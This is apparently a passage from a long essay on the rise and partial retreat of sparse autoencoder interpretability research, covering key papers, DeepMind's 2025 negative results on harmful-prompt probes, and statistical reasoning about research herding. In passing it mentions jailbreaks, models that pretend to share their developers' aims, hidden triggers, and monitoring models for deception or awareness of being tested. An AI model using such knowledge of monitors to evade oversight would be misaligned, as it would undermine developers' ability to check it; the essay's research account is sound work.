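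The results on a small language model were much less clear. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned very different latents, which would not happen if each had found the same true set. Sharkey and his co-authors could not tell whether they had recovered anything real, and they warned that interpreting the largest models this way might cost more than training them. They did not compare the method with any practical alternative. Sharkey later called the language-model results "underwhelming" and suspected that the SAEs had not been trained for long enough.

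*Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, posted in June 2023, reproduced Conjecture's artificial-data result with public code because the original code was proprietary. It mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also reproduced the result.

Two papers that autumn extended the method to real language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, first released in September 2023, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) concluded that a scalable method could resolve superposition in language models. They also reported that SAEs identified the latents a model uses for a given task more precisely than other methods did. This compared SAEs with real alternatives, but the goal was still to explain the model.

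Bricken and colleagues followed in October with a much more detailed study of a one-layer model. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the places where the latent is active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody would have found the Arabic latent by looking at neurons one at a time. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a nearly identical latent.

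These are good reasons to think the latent is real, though Bricken and colleagues say they picked such examples because they were easy to analyse. They beat a baseline of single neurons. They also admitted that, after a long search, they had not found a satisfactory measure of whether an SAE works, so they relied on a mixture of signs, including whether the latents looked interpretable to them.

### Larger models and better SAEs

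In 2024 the largest AI companies made SAEs bigger and more accurate. In an April progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to do more basic science on SAEs and to scale them to larger models.

The same month, members of that team released a new design to counter shrinkage. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used one part of the SAE to decide which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly, and applied the penalty only to the first part. Their Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as the earlier design for a similar reconstruction. The researchers and their colleagues also rated latents without knowing which design they came from, and found the two about equally interpretable. The gap was 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to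 2, which could be chance.

The baseline in that paper was an older SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on how to test whether latents are useful for downstream tasks. A downstream task is a practical test of a method that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, released in May 2024, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, which eased Conjecture's worry about cost. In June, OpenAI researchers released *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. They used Bricken and colleagues' SAE design as their baseline. In July, Google DeepMind gave outsiders early access to what became Gemma Scope, a large collection of pretrained SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Other researchers could use these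 SAEs instead of training their own, which made the method easier to use and test.

Each release showed technical progress, mostly measured against earlier SAEs, but practical successes were much rarer. In early 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) named three, none of them from a founding or scaling paper. One group had used SAEs to find and remove bias in a classifier. Another had found undesirable patterns in a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. A third had stopped a model from writing a certain kind of code when little labelled data was available. Kantamneni and colleagues found these results promising but noted that each covered a single example and that some had compared SAEs with weaker alternatives than others had.

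### How fast the topic grew

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports an April 2025 search of the Scopus database for "mechanistic interpretability", the parent field of research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The search returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. These numbers are too low to describe the field well, since a single online forum had several times as many posts on SAEs alone in 2024.

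That forum is LessWrong, where much alignment research appears before or instead of formal publication. The posts listed under LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* tag, counted by date, give this picture:

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 |
| 2024 | 18 | 24 | 39 | 24 | 105 |

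The count of forum posts rose more than fivefold from 2023 to 2024. It includes tutorials, announcements and at least one post with little connection to SAEs, and it omits papers that nobody posted there. A few prolific groups could account for much of the rise, since the count doesn't show how many people were posting. The drop in the last quarter of 2024 is hard to interpret with data from only one forum.

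Lamsiyah and colleagues sort the studies in their survey by year, but they warn that the yearly counts are not a growth curve, partly because they count a 2024 preprint under 2025 if it was formally published in 2025.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Seventeen of them were on Anthropic's interpretability team, which had hired ten people during 2023. About a third of the field's headcount in the spring of 2024 therefore reflected the hiring decisions of a single employer.

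### Signs that people copied

Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with downstream tasks. They knew of two, both from 2024. In one, SAE latents were worse than plain neurons at separating different kinds of geographic information. In the other, SAEs were less effective than existing methods at making a model forget knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

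This is what one would expect if researchers had tried SAEs on practical problems, failed and kept quiet because everyone else seemed to be succeeding. But the same paper could name only three successes to set against the two failures, which suggests that few people had run such tests at all, in which case there would not have been many failures to hide. Neither number includes attempts that people abandoned without writing them up.

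Sharkey's review of the Conjecture report contains one clear trace of evidence that circulated privately. Writing after the two 2023 papers had appeared, he predicted that SAEs would make active latents too weak and added that people had already observed this in private correspondence. The observation soon became public. A forum post proposed a remedy in February 2024, and Gated SAEs followed in April.

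Newcomers are the most likely to copy others, because they have the least evidence of their own. *Mechanistic?* (2024) cites someone who asked people not yet in doctoral programmes which research area excited them most, and who reported that the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability. This anecdote concerns the whole field rather than sparse autoencoders in particular, and enthusiasm can come from reading good papers as well as from watching other people.

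Readers also gave some weak evidence more weight than its authors did. The Conjecture report included a very tentative estimate that a small model might hold more than 100,000 concepts. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because he had the impression that many people read too much into it despite all the caveats. However, readers can misjudge a public signal in this way without any cascade.

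### Signs that people judged for themselves

People who took up SAEs could examine the work directly as well as see each other's choices. Bricken and colleagues put the latents of 90 dictionaries online for public browsing. Within three weeks, Neel Nanda, who later co-wrote the Gated SAE paper, had posted an open-source replication. Coding exercises appeared in November 2023, ready-trained SAEs for the small model GPT-2 in February 2024, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, in March. A student who doubted SAEs could look at a few dozen latents in an afternoon and form her own opinion.

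Google DeepMind's April update shows that its team tested Anthropic's ideas before adopting them. The team replicated a training technique that Anthropic had proposed in January 2024, found that it did worse than the older one, and improved it until the two performed about equally well. The team also tried several suggestions from Anthropic's February update and adopted only one. It published these disappointing results along with its successes, and included its failed attempts to build simple test models with known answers. Much of this would have gone unpublished in a field where people publish only finished papers, and a search for negative results in formal papers would miss it.

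In these checks, the team tested how best to train an SAE much more than whether an SAE was worth training, and it acknowledged that the lack of a ground truth made progress on SAEs hard. Anthropic's researchers similarly described changes "explicitly focused on lowering loss" in their April update, and said that the loss was not what they ultimately cared about. A researcher can use her own evidence on every technical detail and still rely on other people's judgment of the topic's value.

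Doubts about the value of the topic were public too. In a 2023 tweet cited in *Mechanistic?*, the language researcher Shauli Ravfogel wrote that he strongly suspected the autoencoder was unnecessary for many of the findings in one post, and that others had published many of its claims before. Several sceptical posts then appeared on LessWrong during the period of fastest growth:

- On 22 February 2024, Demian Till asked whether SAEs find "true features".
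- On 5 March, a research report found that SAEs recovered only 9 of 180 facts about the board in a model that plays Othello. This was a rare case where researchers knew roughly what the model should represent.
- On 14 March, another post showed SAEs learning combined latents in small artificial models, as in the "red square" example.
- On 29 March, a post described SAE reconstruction errors as pathological, because they disturb the language model more than random errors of the same size.
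- On 2 August, Lewis Smith argued that a strong form of the idea behind SAEs, that models consist of such separable concepts, could be wrong.
- On 7 November, a post reported that SAEs depend heavily on the data used to train them.

Smith co-authored the Gated SAE paper at Google DeepMind and was later the first author of the March 2025 negative results. His August post received 235 points from readers, more than any other 2024 post under the SAE tag, so people who followed the forum very likely saw it.

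The number of posts rose from 18 in the first quarter of 2024 to 39 in the third, despite public doubts like these. In a fragile cascade, such doubts should have made people fall back on their own evidence, so the rise is some evidence that SAE research was not one. That evidence is limited because some of the later posts came from projects that began before the doubts appeared. Favourable news from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind over the same months may also have outweighed the criticism.

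A flaw in a young method can also be a reason to work on it. Researchers could try to fix shrinkage, for example, or the tendency of SAEs to merge or split concepts. A researcher who thinks SAEs are unreliable may join the topic because she hopes to improve them, so her choice is weak evidence of how well she thinks they work. In Anthropic's April 2024 update, Tom Henighan made a related argument by comparing the superposition hypothesis to the old theory that heat is an invisible fluid. That theory was wrong, but it helped Sadi Carnot work out the principle of the heat engine. Henighan thought the superposition hypothesis might also turn out to be false and still be worth using.

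### Evidence that many people shared

SAE researchers therefore seem to have been responding to the same encouraging evidence more than blindly copying each other. Relying on the same evidence can also mislead many people if that evidence has a common weakness.

Huben and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues worked separately on different language models, and both found that many latents look interpretable. The two papers support each other on that narrow claim, and Bricken and colleagues took the agreement as some reassurance that their own results would carry over to larger models. But both teams were responding to the same hypothesis about superposition. According to Sharkey, who supervised the work by Huben and colleagues, both also used the method from the Conjecture report or a slight modification of it. Later papers measured success in much the same way, by reconstruction, sparsity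 and how interpretable the latents seemed.

Favourable results are much weaker evidence if they may all rely on the same flawed measure. In a rough calculation that starts from even odds that SAEs are useful, five favourable results, each with accuracy 0.7 and independent errors, raise the odds to 69 to 1. If there is a 30 percent chance that all five rely on a measure that gives any SAE a good score, useful or not, the same results raise the odds to only about 1.4 to 1. Each favourable result after the second slightly lowers the odds, because an unbroken run of good scores makes it more likely that the measure is flawed.

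*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (January 2025) reported that SAE quality scores were broadly similar for trained language models and for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. If so, these scores are poor evidence that latents capture what a model has learned.

Not all the evidence had this weakness. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent, the model's predictions changed. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's April 2024 update, Jack Lindsey changed the strength of individual latents and found that this generally affected a small model's output more than other changes of the same size. Tests like these show that the model uses, or at least responds to, the directions an SAE finds, but not that an SAE helps with a practical problem more than a simpler tool would, such as a linear probe, a classifier trained on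 labelled examples to read one property from a model's activations.

By the end of 2024, the field had very little evidence on that question. A broad comparison with simple baselines would therefore be far more informative than another favourable score. Researchers could reasonably change their minds because of it, even if none of them had been in a cascade.

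## The negative results and Google DeepMind's decision of March 2025

Between October 2024 and March 2025, four teams, some with members in common, tested SAEs against simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods mostly performed better. The Google DeepMind team published the last of these tests and announced in the same post that it would put less effort into SAEs.

### The test on harmful prompts

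Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should already make something possible that was hard before. They tested SAEs on detecting when a user asks a model for help with something harmful, even if the user disguises the request.

The usual tool for this is a linear probe. It takes the list of activations $h$ that a model produces for a prompt, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

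$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training on labelled prompts sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that harmful prompts get high probabilities and harmless ones low. A probe on SAE latents works the same way but uses the strengths of a few latents instead of $h$. Smith and colleagues tried probes on a single latent and on up to 50.

The researchers expected the linear probe to do at least as well as SAE probes on prompts that resembled the training data, but thought SAE probes might do better on out-of-distribution prompts, which differ systematically from that data. A linear probe can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful SAE latents should be less prone to this.

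Smith and colleagues used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples came from different collections of prompts and used different jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers also included harmless prompts that contained harmful text. For example, some training prompts only asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request, and some out-of-distribution prompts asked it to repeat such a request in capitals. A probe that only detected dangerous words would misclassify these prompts.

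They scored each probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data, so it misranked about one pair in a thousand on unfamiliar prompts.

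No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could fit the training data and do well on the validation data, but it did clearly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they had been trained on ordinary text rather than conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked no better.

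They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to test whether the SAE was losing information. This probe's AUROC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations well enough for familiar cases but still lose information that a safety monitor would need for new ones.

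SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. When Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in an early version of the data, one seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. This presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, as the team acknowledged. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws in other datasets without SAEs, for instance by looking at which pieces of text a linear probe responded to most strongly.

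Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE probes had failed. The SAEs might have missed or blurred the concepts that make up harmful intent, in which case better SAEs might succeed. Or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts at all, and then even a perfect SAE might do worse than a linear probe. They ended up less sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

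### Probing, steering and unlearning

The three parallel studies covered much more than one task, so their results were harder to dismiss as bad luck in the choice of task than a single failure would have been.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. They focused on four situations where they thought SAEs might have an advantage: very little training data, a rare category, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

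Their main method imitated a researcher choosing among several tools. For each dataset, they picked whichever of five standard methods did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes as an additional option, which should improve the results if SAEs are useful. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC was slightly lower than without SAE probes. With little data or a rare category, adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference on average.

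This method needs validation data that resemble the test data, so for the other two situations the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with a standard probe. The SAE probe again showed no advantage when labels were wrong, and it often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on their French translations.

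Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a small advantage for SAE probes. The Anthropic probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas theirs had used only the value at the last token. When they adopted Anthropic's method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent once they also gave the standard methods a good way to use the whole prompt, which showed that much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak comparison.

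Finally, they tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Over the same period, SAEs improved considerably on the measures most papers reported, so those measures were a poor guide to usefulness on this task.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested SAEs on steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. The test used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, with SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. A language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero.

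They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. The table gives averages over the four layers. "Difference in means" is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that do not. LoRA is a way of training a model further using little compute.

| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
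| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs were far worse at steering models than prompting, which needs no access to a model's activations. SAEs did steer better than linear probes, which had performed best in DeepMind's test.

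The table also suggests that poor labels explain part of the result, as Wu and colleagues accepted. The concepts came from another language model's descriptions of the latents. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent instead, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later used better labels to bring SAE steering close to LoRA, though it remained behind prompting.

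In the earliest of the studies, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (October 2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions and, to exclude lucky guesses, kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for one of the models.

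They looked for latents that were often active on text about biological weapons but rarely on ordinary text. Whenever one of these latents activated, they set it to a large negative value. Setting it to zero, which would only remove the concept, had no useful effect. They compared their method with an existing one that retrains parts of the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text.

Both methods could remove a similar amount of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, but it seemed to disturb the model's predictions of ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the SAE method's side effects were similar or larger overall, and that either SAEs or the way they are used would have to improve a great deal. This result is milder than the other two, since SAEs worked here and did worse on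 only one of two measures of damage.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited the three parallel studies and worried that there were few good results in favor of SAEs. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple methods.

The team decided to give lower priority to understanding and improving SAEs, which it called fundamental SAE research, for the time being. It would keep SAEs as one tool among others and expected them to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour in models. It planned to study differences between models, models deliberately built to deceive, and models that reason at length before they answer.

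The DeepMind team said it might return to SAEs if it found an important and tractable research direction or if others made real progress on the main problems. It did not call SAEs useless or advise everyone to stop working on them, and it recommended topics for those who continued, such as finding out why SAEs fail on practical tasks. It also advised them to spend less time on improving reconstruction and sparsity scores. But it doubted that SAEs or the methods based on them would transform interpretability soon, and it thought they might never do so.

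The team also speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, which can be true even if the method works. If a topic deserves twenty researchers and has fifty, thirty of them would do more good elsewhere, but the topic is still worth pursuing. Smith and colleagues thought the best justification for such a large investment had been the hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability, and this justification weakened as that hope faded.

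The decision also led the team to publish unfinished work. The post collected findings that the team did not consider suitable for a paper, including a new way to train SAEs so that fewer latents are active on more than about a tenth of the text. When a reader questioned this method, a team member replied that they would probably have checked it more thoroughly if they had been continuing with SAEs, but that publishing it seemed better than withholding it. Much of this evidence might have stayed private if the team had continued working on SAEs.

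### How large the shock was

The fragility result concerns small public signals, so whether it applies here depends on how much evidence the four studies provided. Suppose that each was right with probability 0.7 and that their errors were independent. Each then multiplies the odds that SAEs are worth the effort by $0.3/0.7$, and together they multiply them by

$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^4 \approx 0.034$$

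This is enough to lower a belief of 0.967 to one half. In the standard model at the same accuracy, a cascade rests on a belief of only about 0.75. A team that left after these results could therefore have started with much stronger evidence than a cascade provides, so its exit does not show that the herd rested on little evidence.

The accuracy of 0.7 is an assumption. For different amounts of evidence, the next table gives the strongest initial belief that the evidence could bring down to one half. Someone who left because of that evidence alone must have started with a belief no stronger than this.

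| Accuracy of each result | One result | Two independent results | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.967 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.985 | 0.996 |

The four studies overlap quite a lot. This matters because if together they provided only as much evidence as one or two weak results, an exit would be a sign that the original belief was weak too. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the post and the unlearning study. The steering study came from a separate team, led from Stanford, but the team used DeepMind's SAEs and thanked Nanda for suggestions on selecting latents.

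Shared authors do not make a result wrong, but they make it more likely that several studies have the same blind spot. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a common flaw that would make all four studies come out negative even if SAEs were worth the effort. The four results together then multiply the odds by

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^4}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.7^4} \approx 0.34$$

which is only a little stronger than a single result of accuracy 0.7. They could bring a belief of 0.75 down to one half, but nothing much higher, and 0.75 is about the belief in a standard cascade. With a 1 percent chance of a common flaw, the figure would be 0.93. The size of the shock therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well.

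Defects in DeepMind's SAEs are not very likely to be a flaw that the negative results share, because Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on a Llama model with SAEs from a different group, and Farrell and colleagues trained some of their own.

The choice of tasks is a more serious worry. All four studies began with a concept that already had a name or description, such as harmful intent, and tested whether SAEs could detect, add or remove it. Several of the rival methods could learn that concept directly from labelled examples. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that this puts SAEs at a large disadvantage, and that their appeal is that they learn without labels and so might find the concepts a model actually uses. The model's concept of harmful intent, for example, might differ slightly from the benchmark's. A latent that captured the model's concept perfectly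 would then score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though the latent would be the better guide to how the model works.

Sam Marks, a co-author of the work that used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, made a similar objection in an exchange on X, which he copied into the comments. He thought that a probe on a few latents might fail to beat a linear probe even if an SAE broke down a model's activations perfectly. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs.

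This objection weakens the evidence from the DeepMind experiment in particular. Suppose SAEs would lose this test 95 percent of the time if they were not worth the effort, and 60 percent of the time if they were. The loss then multiplies the odds that they are worth the effort by only 0.63, which makes it about as informative as a result that is correct 61 percent of the time.

Nanda replied that this experiment was only part of why he had changed his mind so much. He had also considered the other failed attempts, the technical problems that kept turning up in SAEs, and how narrow or contrived the few successes seemed. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had done slightly worse than linear probes, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He added that members of his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

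Nanda's answer supports the view that public evidence had accumulated, and makes it less plausible that one small signal broke a cascade, at least for this team. The team had also trained SAEs for more than a year and knew their faults first-hand, so it had far more evidence of its own than a follower in the binary model has.

### What the announcement told outsiders

The experiment and the decision gave people outside the team different kinds of evidence. Three of the four studies were already public, so for readers who knew them, the post added one new experiment and the overall judgement of a team with long experience of SAEs.

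That judgement was partly based on the same four studies, so a reader can easily count them twice. Suppose she starts with a belief of 0.967 and the four results lower it to 0.5. If she then treats the decision as a separate signal with an accuracy of 0.9, her belief falls to 0.10. Most of that last drop is a mistake, because the decision gives her new information only to the extent that it reflects the team's unpublished knowledge. For a reader who had seen none of the studies, the decision would be a useful summary of them.

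Because the team was part of a large laboratory, it may also have had better alternatives than most of its readers. A student can learn from the experiment that linear probes are a strong rival, but the team's choice of new topics is a much poorer guide to what she should work on.

There is still good reason to take the team seriously. It had built Gemma Scope and its reputation was tied to SAEs, so it had little to gain from reporting that they did badly. A LessWrong moderator who selected the post for wider attention praised it for seeming well calibrated about how far the team had changed its mind. The team also explained its reasons at length and included results that favoured SAEs, so readers could examine much of the evidence behind the decision for themselves, which people in the standard cascade model cannot do. Those who read only the title, which announced negative results and a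 lower priority for SAE research, were closer to the people in that model.

The replies also showed how differently researchers had thought about SAEs before the news. Marks wrote to the team that he had not fully realised how many people, perhaps most, saw SAEs as a step towards a complete and very accurate account of a model's computation. He agreed that those people should change their minds a good deal. He had treated SAEs as a rough way to sort activations into groups, so the results changed his own view less. Before the announcement, even someone at the centre of the field had misjudged why his colleagues were enthusiastic, and an outsider who only counted papers would probably have misjudged it too.

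Marks and the team also disagreed about which belief the evidence should change. Marks argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier, without anyone examining how it works, is not really an interpretability method, so its outperforming SAEs would count more against interpretability as a whole than against SAEs. If he is right, researchers who leave SAEs for another interpretability topic may be moving to one that the same evidence has also weakened. Tom McGrath, another researcher in the exchange, drew almost the opposite lesson. He cared less about SAEs as a particular design than about learning something new from a model, for which he thought methods without labels were essential.

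Conmy agreed with much of what Marks said and added that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general. He had worked mostly on other things since the project's first experiments, so at least one member of the team had largely moved on before the public announcement.

Another commenter said that he and his colleagues had compared simple methods in a 2023 research programme, but that few people had noticed the results. Linear probes were very good at classifying text but poor for steering, while the difference in means worked well for both. The team had not tested SAEs, which were only just becoming known. The results appeared only as a single figure in a paper on another subject, and he now thought the team should have published them separately. *AxBench* later also found that linear probes were poor for steering, but it found a smaller advantage for the difference in means.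 If the earlier comparison had been better known, researchers might have tested SAEs against these simple methods from the start.

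## Sparse autoencoder research after the decision

SAE research did not collapse after Google DeepMind's announcement. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which covers literature up to 12 October 2026, already includes more studies from 2026 than from any earlier year. The method's reputation did fall among some alignment researchers, and later studies have given them new reasons to doubt it.

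### Publications since 2025

Lamsiyah and colleagues give each of their 138 studies one main topic, and date it by the version they cite:

| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of SAEs | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying latents | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
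| Linguistic structure | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Speech and multimodal models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |

Since Lamsiyah and colleagues selected these studies, the totals are only a rough guide to growth. Still, they are evidence against a collapse. They suggest instead that SAE research is no longer growing faster than the rest of machine learning. The total nearly tripled from 2024 to 2025. If studies keep appearing at the pace seen so far in 2026, the year will end with about 85, 60 percent more than 2025. ICLR (2026), a large machine-learning conference, received 19,525 submissions, 68 percent more than the 11,603 of the year before.

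Work on models that handle speech, images or several kinds of data accounts for 10 of the 13 additional studies. Research on the design of SAEs, which is close to what DeepMind cut back, fell from 23 to 15 percent of the total, but with numbers this small the drop could easily be due to chance.

Publication also lags behind research, so a paper in a 2026 conference volume may report work from before March 2025. Preprints are a better guide to when the work was done, because researchers usually post them soon after finishing. The survey's reference list includes at least five SAE preprints from August and September 2026. Two are about hidden triggers in language models, one is about making models refuse harmful requests, one is about search queries, and one is about statistical adjustment in text data. Even if each took a year, the work would have begun several months after DeepMind's announcement.

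### Who left and who stayed

DeepMind's interpretability team moved further from its original aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post led by Neel Nanda, argued that reverse-engineering whole models had made too little progress towards its near-term goals and that it was time for more pragmatic work. But that same month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, which fits the team's decision in March to keep SAEs as a tool.

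Some of the people behind the March post also kept publishing about SAEs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, for example, co-authored *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in June 2025 and was revised that November. Dense latents are active on a large share of text, and the March post had tried to make them rarer. Much of the work on the paper may date from before the announcement, so it is weak evidence that he kept working on SAEs afterward.

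Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the Conjecture report that started the topic, did stop working on SAEs. Interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso (agarriga) describes the change in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an undated post written after DeepMind's announcement. He says Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs because of its theoretical views on the nature of concepts in these models. The group began to break down a model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it computes, instead of its activations. This looks more like a move to a rival method than a reaction to failed experiments.

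Anthropic kept working with SAEs, and in its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* it described them as "a valuable tool" for characterising safety-related behaviour in its models. Its researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for latents that were active in it, and use those to monitor other transcripts. Some latents represent general tendencies, such as distress or a model's awareness that it is being tested.

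According to the note, this is laborious because an ordinary SAE processes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 activations to interpret, many of them about grammar or particular words. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson therefore averaged the model's activations over each turn of the conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, which would leave 100 activations in this example.

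They tried the turn-averaged SAE on a small open model that had wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A Claude model comparing the two methods chose the turn-averaged latents as the better full description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But it identified the right turn from ten candidates only 74 percent of the time with turn-averaged latents, compared with 95 percent with ordinary ones. Both tests compared one kind of SAE with another, so they don't show whether either finds anything that a language model would miss when reading the transcript. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

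Other groups built new SAEs. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues released SAEs for three Qwen3 models, citing the high cost of training and the shortage of open SAEs (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to two audio models, Whisper and HuBERT. More than half of the latents stayed consistent when training was repeated with a different random seed. In October 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire reported that it had worked with Rakuten to deploy probes on SAE latents that detect personal data.

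### New evidence about what SAEs find

The 2025 studies mostly examined whether SAEs were useful. In 2026, several researchers returned to the older question of whether SAEs find the right concepts.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, or 32 per dimension, with about 20 active at a time. Sharkey and colleagues had used only two directions per dimension in 2022, which makes the problem much easier. Korznikov and colleagues gave each SAE the correct number of latents and specified how many should be active.

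The results depended heavily on the design of the SAE. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number across many inputs, closely matched just three. Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions much rarer than others, as some concepts are in real text. TopK now recovered 43 percent, and three other designs recovered between 7 and 9 percent. All four designs still reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally take as a good sign.

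Nearly all the recovered directions were the most common ones. This is a bigger problem for safety research than for most other uses, because the behaviour safety researchers most want to catch, such as deliberate deception, may be rare in the training text.

This check is impossible on real language models, so for those Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had partly random components. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on the interpretability of their latents, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 at detecting concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 at making targeted changes to a model's answers.

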